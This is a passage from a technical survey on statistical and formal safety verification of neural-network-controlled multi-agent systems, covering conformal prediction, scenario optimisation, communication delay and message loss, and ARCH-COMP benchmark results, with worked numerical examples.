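Conformal prediction turns recorded errors into such a set. For example, an engineer might want to know how wide a margin to put around a model's predictions of where the agents will go.

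1. Choose a *score* that is larger the more a run deviates from its prediction, such as the largest distance between an agent and its predicted position.
2. Collect m runs that played no part in building the model, and compute the score of each. These runs are the *calibration set*.
3. Sort the scores and pick the one with rank (m + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
4. Use that score as the margin for the next run.

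With 99 runs and an allowed error of 5%, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th smallest score is 1.3 metres, the next run stays within 1.3 metres of its prediction with probability at least 95%.

The argument requires the runs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 scores (99 old and one new) is equally likely. Independent runs from the same distribution are exchangeable. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 95 smallest with probability 95%. If it is, it cannot exceed the 95th smallest of the old scores. The argument holds regardless of the model's quality, and a poor model only leads to a wider margin.

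The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, and the true coverage varies from set to set. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) gives the distribution of the true coverage, which for 99 runs is Beta(95, 5). About one calibration set in ten therefore produces a margin that more than 7.9% of future runs exceed. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that at most 5% of future runs will exceed the margin has to use the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th.

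### Twenty agents over fifty steps

A set for 20 agents over 50 steps can fail in 1,000 ways, one for each agent and step. If each gets its own margin and an equal share of the allowed 5% error, its allowed error is 0.005%. The rank is at most the number of runs, m, only if m + 1 is at least 20,000, so the method needs at least 19,999 runs.

The alternative is to score each run by its worst agent at its worst step. This gives one score per run, and 19 runs are enough if the largest score is used as the margin. With 18 runs, the required rank would still be 19, so no finite margin would have the guarantee.

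The drawback is that one margin applies to every agent at every step. If the model predicts positions to within 0.1 metres at step 1 but only to within 2 metres at step 50, every agent gets a margin of about 2 metres from the start. Calibrating on the minimum of 19 runs is also unreliable, since 38% of calibration sets of that size give a margin whose true error rate is above 5%.

Weights repair much of the looseness. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, multiply each error by a weight before taking the maximum:

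R = max(α₁R₁, α₂R₂, …).

If the calibrated bound on R is R\*, the margin for event j is R\*/αⱼ. Weights of 10 at step 1 and ½ at step 50 scale both typical errors in the example to 1, and the margins shrink back to about 0.1 and 2 metres. The engineer must choose the weights before calibration, using other runs.

Hashemi and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables and a neural controller, over 100 steps. This gives 1,200 events, one per variable per step. They trained a second network to predict the whole run from its starting state, used the tool NNV to bound this network's output over all allowed starting states, and widened the result by the conformal margins. For a level of 99.99%, they used 20,000 calibration runs, while an earlier method with a separate margin per event would have needed 24 million. In 300,000 further runs, the margins held in 99.99%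 of them. Training took about two hours, and the set computation took less than three minutes. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) replaces the predicting network with a least-squares model and propagates the starting set and the inputs as zonotopes.

Probabilities for single decisions add up, as separate margins do. PT-LiRPA, a method from Marzari and colleagues, bounds the probability that a policy chooses an unsafe action when its input is uncertain. With a bound of 0.01% per decision, 20 agents acting over 50 steps could still have a 10% chance of at least one unsafe action.

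### Why the run is the unit of sampling

Agents in the same run share the same conditions, so 20 agents from one run are not 20 independent samples. Suppose that one run in ten has strong wind, which pushes every agent 2 metres off course, and that agents in calm runs stay within 0.1 metres. If an engineer treats the agents of one calm run as 20 samples, the margin is 0.1 metres, and it fails if the next run is windy. The probability of a calm run followed by a windy one is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, which exceeds the 5% failure rate the rule is meant to guarantee. With 19 separate runs, the margin fails only if all 19 are calm and the next is windy, which has a probability of 1.4%.

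Agents that react to one another are statistically dependent even without wind, and so are successive steps of one run. Whole runs can still be independent, which is why the worst-case score for each run is valid.

A score for the whole team can also allow a few robots to fail. In Cherenson and Panagou (2026), *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, each mission gives one score for each class of robot, such as ground robots and aerial robots. If five robots track a target and at least four have to stay accurate, the score is the fourth smallest of their five errors. The guarantee holds for each class separately, so a team with two classes, each with a failure rate of up to 5%, may fail in up to 10% of missions.

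The robots can find this score without a central computer by exchanging messages with their neighbours to minimise a total penalty. For a candidate value q, each robot's penalty is the distance between q and its error, multiplied by 0.7 if the error is above q and by 0.3 if it is below. The total is smallest at the fourth error. Raising q from there adds 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 per unit and removes only 0.7, while lowering it adds 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 and removes 0.9. Cherenson and Panagou also derive an upper bound on the score that is valid after a limited number of message rounds, so the robots need not wait until their estimates agree.

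### Scenario optimisation and holdout tests

*Scenario optimisation* looks for the smallest set of a chosen shape that contains all the sampled runs. If the shape has d adjustable parameters and the optimisation problem is convex, the set misses more than a fraction ε of future runs with probability at most β, provided that the number of runs N satisfies

Σᵢ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, with i from 0 to d − 1.

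C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N runs. If the only parameter is a common margin, the condition is (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, which requires at least 59 runs for ε = β = 5%. Using a separate rectangle for each of the 20 agents at each of the 50 steps requires 1,000 rectangles with four parameters each, or 4,000 parameters in total.

| Set for 20 agents over 50 steps, 5% allowed error | Type of guarantee | Runs needed |
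|---|---|---|
| One margin for all, from the worst score per run | On average over calibration sets | 19 |
| One margin for all, from the worst score per run | With 95% confidence | 59 |
| 1,000 separate margins | On average over calibration sets | 19,999 |
| 1,000 separate rectangles, fitted to the runs | With 95% confidence | about 82,000 |

Scenario optimisation can also discard a few extreme runs to make the set smaller, at the cost of more runs in total.

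A *holdout test* keeps the set or policy fixed and counts how often it fails in fresh runs. For example, Farooq and Iqbal's networks collided in about 20 of 10,000 simulated episodes (0.2%). With 95% confidence, their collision probability is therefore below 0.3% for starting states drawn from the same distribution as in the simulation. Rare events require many more runs. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one run in a million ends in a collision takes about 3 million runs without one. Lin and Bansal's correction of learned value functions also relies on a bound for sampled runs.

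Dietrich and colleagues compared the three methods on an oscillator with two state variables, using a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹. With 1,500 test runs, the holdout method certified an error of 2.3% and conformal prediction 2.8%. With 15,000 runs, the certified errors were 0.73% and 0.84%. The results differ because conformal prediction requires the engineer to fix the error rate before seeing the calibration data. To use the number of failures observed in a test, the engineer has to prove the bound for every possible number of failures at once.

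They also prove that conformal prediction and scenario optimisation with discarded runs produce the same set when their parameters match. They recommend a holdout test or scenario optimisation for guarantees with a stated confidence. Conformal prediction is useful when the original set is poor and needs adjusting. They needed 72,347 calibration runs to bring coverage within half a percentage point of 95%, compared with 1,047 to bring it within five points.

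### Predicting other drivers

Conformal prediction is also useful when one vehicle has to move among others that it doesn't control. Muthali, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction*, start from a neural network that forecasts the steering and acceleration of the three nearest vehicles. A second, linear model estimates the forecast's error from the network's own measures of uncertainty. After every step, the method adjusts a margin θ on the actions:

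θ ← θ + ξ(miss − α),

where *miss* is 1 if the actual action fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and ξ is the size of the adjustment. A Hamilton-Jacobi calculation then converts the intervals of actions into the positions that each vehicle could reach.

For a total error of γ with N vehicles, the method sets the error per vehicle to α = 1 − (1 − γ)^(1/N). With γ = 5% and N = 3, α is 1.70%, so one miss raises θ as much as about 58 hits lower it. The formula assumes that the vehicles act independently, given everything that has happened so far. Dividing 5% by three gives 1.67% without this assumption, so assuming independence gains very little.

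On 100 recorded traffic scenes, the sets contained all three vehicles in 96% to 99% of cases, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. An earlier method without calibration reached 82% to 93%. The sets' average area grew from 39 square metres at half a second ahead to 3,713 at three seconds. In another 200 scenes, a planner that used these sets had no collisions and covered 54% of the distance to its goal, compared with 31% for another conformal method. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, so they could not react to the planner. Even if the scenes are independent, the absence of collisions in 200 scenes only shows, with 95% confidence, that the collision rate is below 1.5%.

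The adjustment rule controls the share of misses over a long period. Muthali and colleagues claim a probability at each moment, which is stronger and doesn't follow from a long-run share. The method could miss regularly at one dangerous crossing and still meet its long-run target by rarely missing on empty roads.

### When the margin changes the behaviour

A margin calibrated on recorded runs can lose its statistical guarantee if other agents respond to it. For example, a car that plans with a wide margin around a pedestrian's predicted path may slow down, and the pedestrian may then cross instead of waiting. The calibration recordings show pedestrians in front of a faster car, so the new run is no longer exchangeable with them.

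Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, handle this by updating the margin in rounds. The first margin has to be one that engineers already know to be safe. The car carries out the resulting plan many times, and the recordings give a new calibrated margin q. Before the car changes its plan, the method adds an allowance for the pedestrian's reaction:

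new margin = q + β × (largest change in the car's actions).

The factor β bounds how far the pedestrian's path can shift per unit change in the car's actions. The allowance preserves the guarantee from one round to the next. Under further conditions, the margin and the plan converge. Simulations of a car with a pedestrian and of a quadcopter support these results.

β is the weak point because it is derived from assumed limits on how strongly each agent's next position depends on the current ones. If differences in position can grow by 10% per step, they can grow by a factor of 117 over 50 steps. No amount of recorded data can prove such a limit for a pedestrian.

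Cherenson and Panagou apply the same idea to teams, with one margin per class of robot. They compare two missions with the same starts and random disturbances but different margins, and bound the increase in the score by a number M. The calibrated value plus M is then valid under the new margins. They demonstrate this on a team that carries a load together, a formation that avoids obstacles and a group that tracks a target. Because the robots are under common control, engineers know their dynamics and policies and have a better basis for such a bound than with pedestrians.

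*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) recalibrates repeatedly and gives conditions under which the process converges. In simulations with two and three agents, the success rate was up to 9.6% higher than with other conformal methods.

### Probabilities calculated from a model

In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) calculate a probability without sampling. They analyse a version of the climb-or-descend adviser that uses nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 25 neurons. In their random model, the other aircraft accelerates upward, accelerates downward or does neither, each with probability one third, and the choice is redrawn every second. The pilot follows each advisory one second late and accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time.

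As Julian and Kochenderfer did, they list the possible advisories in each cell of states with ReluVal. Cells in which the aircraft are too close at the end get the probability 1. Working backward, every other cell c gets the bound

P(c) = max over a of Σᵢ pᵢ · (largest P(c′) among the cells that outcome i can reach),

where a is one of the cell's possible advisories and pᵢ is the probability of outcome i. Suppose an advisory has three equally likely outcomes, and the worst cells they can reach have bounds of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12. This advisory gives 0.07. If another possible advisory gives 0.10, then P(c) is 0.10. Taking the worst case twice ensures that the bound is never too low.

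Coarse cells make the upper bound on the probability of a near mid-air collision far too high. In a simplified model where the other aircraft descends at a fixed rate, the first grid of 340,000 cells gave a bound of 1, which is uninformative. Splitting the cells where outcomes differed most reduced the bound to 2.7%, with 12 million cells. For the full model, the calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores and proved that the probability is below 6.1% from any starting state 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

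A proof for every run would fail here because the pilot could react wrongly every time. A guarantee from sampled runs would hold only on average over the starting states. Katz and colleagues' bound covers the worst starting state, but it depends on their random model, which draws a new reaction every second. The model therefore gives five wrong seconds in a row a probability of only 0.2⁵ = 0.03%, although a pilot who has misheard an advisory may well fly the wrong way for that long.

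The calculation also involves only one neural controller, because the other aircraft does not react. Adding a second controller would enlarge the state considerably. A random model of this kind could include lost messages, which the next section covers.

### Bad starts and opponents

Like Lin and Bansal's bound, every sampled guarantee averages over starting conditions, so a guarantee with 5% error can still hold if 4% of starts are head-on encounters and the policy fails in all of them. One remedy is to calibrate each type of encounter separately. For ten types, with 95% confidence that all ten margins are valid, this takes 104 runs per type, compared with 59 in total without the split. Each guarantee still averages over the starting conditions within its type.

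An opponent can deliberately look for the bad cases, as Bak and Tran did when they searched for collisions. When the altitude difference varied, a typical batch of 1.5 million random runs contained no collisions. Such a batch would have shown with 95% confidence that at most two runs in a million end in a collision. That bound would have been correct, but only for aircraft that meet at random.

Drawing more random samples does not solve this problem. The analysis has to treat the opponent's choices as worst cases and only the remaining uncertainty, such as wind or sensor noise, as random. This brings back the conservatism and heavy computation of the Hamilton-Jacobi game.

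### When deployment differs from simulation

Robust conformal prediction allows for a limited difference between simulated and real runs. Hashemi and colleagues measure this difference by the *total variation distance* τ, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. A margin that holds for 95% of simulated runs then holds for at least 95% − τ of real ones. To guarantee 1 − ε in deployment, one has to calibrate for slightly more than 1 − ε + τ. This is impossible if τ is at least ε, so no number of simulated runs can give a 95% guarantee when τ is 5 percentage points.

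In their tests, they increased the random noise after calibration. The last two columns give the share of runs that stayed within the margin.

| System | Increase in noise (standard deviation) | Measured shift τ | Guaranteed level | Ordinary margin | Robust margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 34% | 0.14 | 80% | 70.9% | 88.6% |
| Quadcopter | 48% | 0.24 | 70% | 49.6% | 80.5% |
| Unstable oscillator | 38% | 0.21 | 77% | 55.7% | 95.9% |

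The robust margin achieved its guaranteed level every time, while the ordinary margin never did. But a moderate increase in noise lowered the guaranteed level to 80% or less, which is of little use for avoiding collisions. For the quadcopter, the complete reachable sets contained all 10,000 test runs even without the correction, because the set computation added enough slack to compensate for the error.

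The method also requires a value for τ. Hashemi and colleagues estimated it from 300,000 runs of the shifted system, which they could simulate. An engineer with that many recordings of the real system could calibrate on them directly.

Recalibrating during operation, as the rule of Muthali and colleagues does, needs no estimate of τ. However, its guarantee covers only the long-run share of misses, and it widens the margin only after the agents have left it.

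## Sensing error, communication delay and lost messages

Most of the proofs so far assume that every policy receives the exact, current state of the agents it reacts to. Real robots depend on sensors and radio links, so their information can be inexact, late or missing. If x(k) is the joint state at step k, a verifier can model each case by changing what the policy receives:

| Departure | The policy receives | The verifier adds | Cost |
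|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | x(k) + e(k), with every entry of e(k) between −ε and ε | A box around the state | No new state variables, but a wider input range for the network |
| Delay of s steps | x(k − s) | A buffer with the last s states | A joint state s + 1 times as long |
| Message loss | The newest value that has arrived | A switch for each message, and the last value received | Up to 2ᵀ patterns for T messages |

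The equations of motion still use the true state x(k) in all three cases.

### A box around the state

The verifier assumes the error e(k) takes its worst value at every step. The proof therefore covers a sensor that is always off in the same direction as well as one whose errors fluctuate, but not an occasional error outside the box.

The harm an error does depends on the policy. In the two-vehicle example, a follower that copies each displacement with an error of up to 0.1 can collide at step 30, because its errors add up. If the follower instead copies each displacement exactly and also corrects half of its spacing error, using a gap measured to within 0.1, each correction is wrong by at most 0.05. Earlier errors halve at every step, so the gap stays within 0.1 of 3 forever.

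Julian and Kochenderfer added measurement error to the analysis of their turn-advising system, allowing position errors of up to 5% of the distance between the aircraft. When the aircraft are 10,000 feet apart, the error can reach 500 feet, which is also the horizontal separation below which they count a near mid-air collision. They enlarged every cell to cover the error before bounding the networks, and ReluVal took about 100 times as long, which is on the order of 20,000 processor-hours compared with 227 originally. The proof also failed because, in many cells, the networks could now advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, whatever the previous advisory was, so the system might keep reversing until the aircraft met. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalising reversals more heavily or blocking repeated ones.

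For teams, *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* adds the sensing error to the MILP as extra variables, so its safety test holds for every error within the limits. However, its model gives all the networks the same measured joint state, whereas robots with their own sensors can get different measurements. Suppose two robots meet head-on, and the rule is that robot 1 passes to the south and robot 2 to the north if robot 2 is further north, and the reverse otherwise. With a shared measurement they always choose different sides, even if the measurement is wrong. But if robot 2 is really 0.1 units further north, and robot 1 measures 0.3 while robot 2 measures −0.2, both go south. The MILP could cover this case by giving each network its own error variables.

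### A buffer of past states

To model a delay of s steps, the verifier adds the last s states to the joint state. At each step the newest state enters this buffer and the oldest leaves it. The update only copies states, so it adds no binary variables to a MILP. The delay adds much more work for methods that use a grid. With 10 intervals per variable, the grid for two agents with four state variables each has 10⁸ cells, and a one-step delay increases that to 10¹⁶. If each agent knows its own state immediately and only its neighbours' states arrive late, the buffer needs to hold only the neighbours' states.

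The verifier must also add the equations of motion that link successive buffered states. Otherwise, an inductive proof allows any combination of these states, including one in which a neighbour jumped 100 units in one step.

In the two-vehicle example, suppose both vehicles are moving 2 units per step, 3 units apart, and the follower copies what the leader did s steps ago. If the leader stops, the follower keeps going for s more steps, and the gap falls to

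3 − 2s.

For a delay of one step this leaves a gap of 1. For two steps it is −1, a collision.

The buffer's initial contents also matter. If both vehicles start from rest, the follower sets off s steps late, so the gap widens before it closes and never falls below 3. Let g be the gap and B the sum of the displacements in the buffer. When the leader moves d and the follower copies the oldest entry b, both g and B change by d − b, so g − B stays constant. With a one-step delay, an initial gap of 3 and a buffered displacement of 2, g − B is always 1. Since B is never negative, the gap is at least 1 at every step. A verifier that filled the buffer with zeros would miss the collision at a delay of two steps.

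Delays can also occur between a decision and its execution. Julian and Kochenderfer modelled the late pilot mentioned in the first section this way, using a buffer that holds advisories instead of states. A pilot who is up to three seconds late may follow any of the last three advisories, so the verifier takes the union of the cells that each could lead to. With nine advisories, each cell can have up to 9³ = 729 histories instead of 9, although many may never occur. The rule against repeated reversals, which restored the proof, requires a further count in the state.

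In continuous time, no finite buffer is exact, because the rate of change depends on the state a fixed time earlier, so the system's future depends on a whole stretch of its recent path. *Delay differential equations* describe such systems. *Over- and Under-Approximating Reachable Sets for Perturbed Delay Differential Equations* (2018) computes reachable sets for one class of them by following the boundary of the starting set, and allows for disturbances that vary with time. Its systems have no neural controllers.

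### Lost messages as a switch

Let the switch δ be 1 at a step where the message arrives and 0 where it does not. The verifier's model of the closed loop must include what the policy does when δ = 0. A common choice is to repeat the last move. The following run shows how this affects the copying follower.

| Step | Leader moves | Message | Follower moves | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | arrives | 2 | 3 |
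| 2 | 0 | lost | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | arrives | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | lost | 2 | −1 |

The vehicles collide even though no two consecutive messages are lost. Each loss can shrink the gap by up to 2 units, and the follower never recovers that distance because it copies displacements and ignores the gap. Limiting consecutive losses is therefore not enough to keep this policy safe. Even a guarantee of at most one loss in any 100 messages ensures safety only for the first 100 steps.

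The follower that corrects half of its spacing error can tolerate isolated message losses if each message carries the leader's position as well as its displacement and the neural network's error is ignored. Each message that arrives halves the gap's deviation from 3. If the next message is lost, the follower repeats its last move, including the correction. This removes the other half of the deviation and leaves only the change in the leader's displacement, which is at most 2. The gap therefore never falls below 1 as long as no two consecutive messages are lost, however many are lost in total. Two consecutive losses can still cause a collision, since the leader may stop while the follower advances 2 units twice.

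The copying follower would also be safe if it stopped whenever a message was lost, since the leader never reverses. But a real car can't stop within one step, and a platoon that stops at every lost message spreads out and makes slow progress.

Over T steps, a single link has 2ᵀ possible patterns of message loss, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 steps. If ten agents all send to one another, there are 90 links and 2⁹⁰ possible outcomes at every step. The verifier can avoid following each pattern by *merging*. At every step, it computes the next reachable set once assuming the message arrives and once assuming it is lost, then continues from the union of the two. For one link and 50 steps, this takes 100 set computations.

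A fully merged set does not show how many messages have been lost, so a proof that relies on a limit on losses has to keep some of that history. If a run may contain at most one loss, two sets per step are enough, one for runs with no loss so far and one for runs with one. A limit of the form "at most m losses in any K consecutive messages" is called *weakly hard*. For two losses in any ten, the verifier must track the last nine outcomes, of which 46 combinations respect the limit. *Stability Analysis for Nonlinear Weakly Hard Real-Time Control Systems* (2020) gives conditions under which a nonlinear system still settles under such a limit, and *SAW* (2020) is a tool for analysing safety, but neither covers teams of neural-network-controlled agents.

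One can also treat the losses as random. If each message is lost with probability 0.1%, independently of the others, the chance of two or more losses in 50 steps is 0.12%. This is an upper bound on the copying follower's collision probability for every leader, because one loss cannot cause a collision. With 5% losses the same calculation gives 72%, which is too high to be useful. Independence is also doubtful, because interference tends to last. If the same 0.1% of messages are lost in bursts of five, the chance of at least two losses in 50 steps rises to about 1%. The backward calculation of Katz and colleagues, described in the previous section, could include losses as one more random outcome if each cell also records the last message that arrived. Conformal margins do not need a loss model, but they cover only the delays and losses that occurred in the recorded runs.

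### Enlarging the last known position

The usual conservative treatment needs neither a buffer nor a list of patterns. It assumes that a neighbour may be anywhere within its top speed times the age of the data. A vehicle that can drive at 20 m/s and last reported its position 0.5 seconds ago is somewhere within

20 × 0.5 = 10 metres

of that position. Any measurement error is added to this radius.

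The age of the data accounts for both delay and loss. If a vehicle sends its position every 0.1 seconds, messages take up to 0.2 seconds to arrive, and at most two in a row are lost, the data are never more than 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5 seconds old. A limit on consecutive losses is enough here because each new position removes the uncertainty left by earlier losses, whereas the copying follower's uncertainty accumulates.

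An uncertainty radius of ten metres is large on a road with lanes three or four metres wide. If the message also contains an exact velocity and the vehicle cannot accelerate at more than 5 m/s², its position after 0.5 s can differ from the extrapolated one by at most ½ × 5 × 0.5² = 0.625 metres. This smaller radius depends on the acceleration limit and the accuracy of the velocity.

A verifier can use the same idea to treat delay as measurement error. In the first experiment of Dong and colleagues, agents move at most 1 unit per step along each axis, so a one-step delay puts a position off by at most 1 unit, twice the error they allowed. Their test used exact velocities, but with a delay those would be out of date too. This method needs no buffer, but the verifier no longer tracks how the old value is related to the new one. For the copying follower with a one-step delay, it would know only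 that the received displacement and the actual one are both between 0 and 2. It would report a possible collision at step 2, although with the buffer it can prove that the gap never falls below 1.

A contract can state how old the data may be. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (Incer, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues, 2024) considers components that run on separate processors, each with its own clock. A map between two clocks gives the tick from which one component reads the other's data, so a limit on delay becomes a condition on that map. In the paper's example, a planner sends trajectories to a fast low-level controller that balances a pendulum. The planner's contract assumes that the state estimate is accurate and not too old, that the planner's clock ticks within a minimum and a maximum period, and that the state's variation is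 bounded. Together, the age limit and the bounded variation limit the error from old data, as top speed times age does. The system worked when the implementation respected these limits and failed when it violated them. The example has one pendulum and no neural network.

### Planning and barrier methods that allow for delay

Enlarging a neighbour's position accounts for the movements it could physically make. Agents that share their planned trajectories can allow for much less movement, but then an agent must not switch to a new plan before the others know about it. This problem affects the quadrotors of Phillips and colleagues, which broadcast boxes covering their next 4 seconds of flight. If a message is lost, the old boxes still cover part of the coming flight, but only if the sender has not changed its plan since.

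*Robust MADER* (Kondo, Figueroa and colleagues, 2023) avoids collisions between drones when message delays have a known maximum. A drone publishes a new trajectory but keeps flying its old one for at least the maximum delay, while it checks the new one against any trajectories it receives. It commits to the new trajectory only if it finds no conflict, then publishes its decision. Suppose messages take up to 0.5 seconds, and drones A and B publish conflicting trajectories at 0 and 0.2 seconds. A may commit at 0.5 seconds without having heard from B. But A's trajectory reaches B by then, and B's check lasts until 0.7 seconds, so B discards its new trajectory and stays on its old one. The drone that publishes later always receives the other's trajectory before its own check ends.

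In simulation the method produced collision-free trajectories in every case, compared with 83% for the next best method that also lets drones plan independently and at any time. Kondo and colleagues also flew six drones among two moving obstacles at up to 5.8 m/s. The network delay averaged 49.8 milliseconds and peaked at 483, so a drone could travel 0.3 metres during an average delay and 2.8 metres during the longest. A check based on the average delay would have been far too short for the longest one, and the test doesn't prove that delays can't be longer still. The method also doesn't handle lost messages. If a message never arrives, A and B would both commit. An earlier planner that Kondo and colleagues describe, AsyncBVC, tolerates lost messages and needs no maximum delay. It keeps each new trajectory within planes that separated the drones earlier, which can rule out many good routes,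 and it guarantees safety only at discrete points in time. None of these planners uses a neural policy.

Learned barrier functions also need current data, since each agent's condition depends on its neighbours' states. Ballotta and Talak (2024), in *Safe Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems with Communication Delays*, found that training a distributed controller without regard to delay can make it much less safe. In their method, every message contains the sender's state, its previous action and the time of sending. A neural predictor uses these and the age of each message to estimate where the neighbour is now. A graph neural network then uses the estimates to compute a correction to the robot's goal-seeking action. Training alternates between the predictor and the other two networks (the controller and the barrier function), because training all three at once failed.

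The predictor considerably improved safety in simulated collision avoidance, but the paper's theorem assumes that messages arrive instantly, and the paper gives no bound on the predictor's error. The robots also discard data older than a threshold, which works against safety when messages stop, because a neighbour with no recent data drops out of the controller's input. If it was the only neighbour, the correction becomes zero and the robot heads for its goal as if it were alone. If the controller instead enlarged the neighbour's position to account for missing data, the enlarged region would keep growing while the neighbour was silent.

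Delay can also make a formation unstable, because late signals can add energy to the motion. Notomista, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Passivity-Based Decentralized Control of Multi-Robot Systems With Delays Using Control Barrier Functions*, prevent this with a barrier condition that keeps the team dissipative, meaning that it does not generate energy. Each robot solves a small convex problem without global information. They demonstrated the method on mobile robots holding a formation. Keeping the team dissipative does not by itself keep the robots apart.

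### Neural loops, alone and in teams

Most work on single neural loops concerns temporary loss of feedback. In *Adaptive Deep Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a network learns the equations of motion during operation. When measurements stop, the controller uses the learned model to predict the state from the last measurement, and it modifies the barrier condition to allow for prediction error. When measurements return, it resets the prediction. *Simultaneous Online System Identification and Control* (2023) gives *dwell-time conditions* for stability, which restrict how long the system may run with and without feedback. Such limits are necessary because prediction errors can compound. If an error can grow at a rate equal to its own size per second, an error of 0.05 can reach about 1 in three seconds. In both papers the network models the motion but does not choose the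 actions.

Timing can vary even when every message arrives. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) verifies an image-based neural controller that acts continuously instead of at fixed steps. It notes that real systems do neither, and leaves varying rates to future work. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* covers controllers with uncertain knowledge of the state. Neither paper includes messages between agents.

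There seems to be no published reachability proof for several neural agents with delayed or lost messages, though some work from 2025 and 2026 comes close. Barzegaran, Han and Jafarkhani (2026), in *An Encoded Corrective Double Deep Q-Networks for Multi-Agent Control Systems*, train interconnected agents on a network model with delay, noise and agents that sample at different times. Messages help the agents reconstruct the joint state and project old information forward in time, but the agents are trained and evaluated for performance, not safety. *Safe Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Minimal Communication* (2025) does address safety, but only for linear dynamics. It assumes a fixed worst-case delay for each pair of agents and uses as few messages as possible. The delays limit which past measurements can influence which actions, and the search for controllers remains convex under a technical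 condition. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* analyses agents that exchange learned messages, but does not appear to model late or missing ones. The method of Hosseini and colleagues for networks with memory might be adapted, since a buffer is a simple kind of memory.

The per-agent computation of Gates and colleagues could also handle late data with little extra work. To bound vehicle 3's action at step k when its data is s steps old, the verifier would use vehicle 2's box from step k − s for the policy's input and the current box for the equations of motion, both of which it has already computed. If the data may be anything from 0 to A steps old, one box around vehicle 2's last A + 1 boxes covers every pattern of delay and loss within that limit. The induction that proves the original method sound still applies. In the platoon,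 each program would grow from 39 variables to 42. The bounds would be looser, though, because the separate boxes leave out how vehicle 2's old state relates to its current one, and the proof for two vehicles that copy each other's moves depends entirely on that relation.

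## How many agents, how large a network and how long a horizon

Researchers often summarise what a verification method can do in one number, such as 1,024 drones, 500 neurons or 50 steps. At least five numbers affect how hard it is to prove something about a team:

- *Agents.* What counts is how many agents react to one another, since a verifier can analyse independent agents one at a time.
- *State variables per agent.* Multiplied by the number of agents, they give the length of the joint state.
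- *Neurons per policy.* The undecided neurons, which may be on or off within the input set, cause most of the difficulty.
- *Steps.* Each step adds another evaluation of every policy, and the over-approximation from one step feeds into the next.
- *Size of the starting set.* A wider set leaves more neurons undecided and often needs more splitting.

A good result on number of agents, network size or horizon may only mean that the test was easy in other respects. In the two-vehicle example, separate boxes fail at step 2 or at step 15, depending only on the range of the leader's possible moves. The contract search of Ghasemi and colleagues handled 10,000 subsystems, but only with very weak coupling between them.

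### Twelve closed loops in competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition for tools that verify dynamical systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its category for systems with neural controllers, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. The aim was to show what current tools can do, without ranking them. Each network has at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and each controller takes at most 12 inputs.

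The table gives times in seconds for CORA, JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach. CROWN-Reach bounds the network with linear functions and encloses the motion with Taylor models. The table omits the fourth tool, immrax, which reported results on only five benchmarks. "Violated" means that the tool found a run that breaks the requirement, and "smaller start" means that it succeeded only from a smaller starting set.

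| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden neurons | Steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car behind a braking car | 6 | 100 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Cart with a rotating weight, ReLU network | 4 | ≤ 1,000 | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| Simple car driving to a goal | 4 | 500 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Climb-or-descend adviser | 3 | 100 in each of 9 networks | 10 | under 0.3 per case | under 0.4 per case | under 0.1 per case |
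| Single pendulum | 2 | ≤ 1,000 | 20 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | ≤ 1,000 | 20 | undecided | 67 | 825 |
| Airplane | 12 | ≤ 1,000 | 20 | violated | violated | violated |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 192 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | smaller start |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | undecided | no result | smaller start |
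| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 128 | 30 | 412 | 135 | undecided |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 128 | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Pole balanced on a cart (CartPole) | 4 | ≤ 1,000 | 500 | smaller start | undecided | no result |

The quadrotor has to climb to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within 5 seconds. Its three positions and three velocities each start between −0.4 and 0.4. CROWN-Reach split this starting set into 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 pieces and needed almost an hour. JuliaReach produced a proof in 10 seconds, but only for starting values between −0.004 and 0.004. That range is a hundredth as wide in each of six variables, so the starting set has a trillionth of the volume. It would be true that JuliaReach verifies a quadrotor with 12 state variables over 50 steps in 10 seconds, but misleading to say so without giving the size of the starting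 set.

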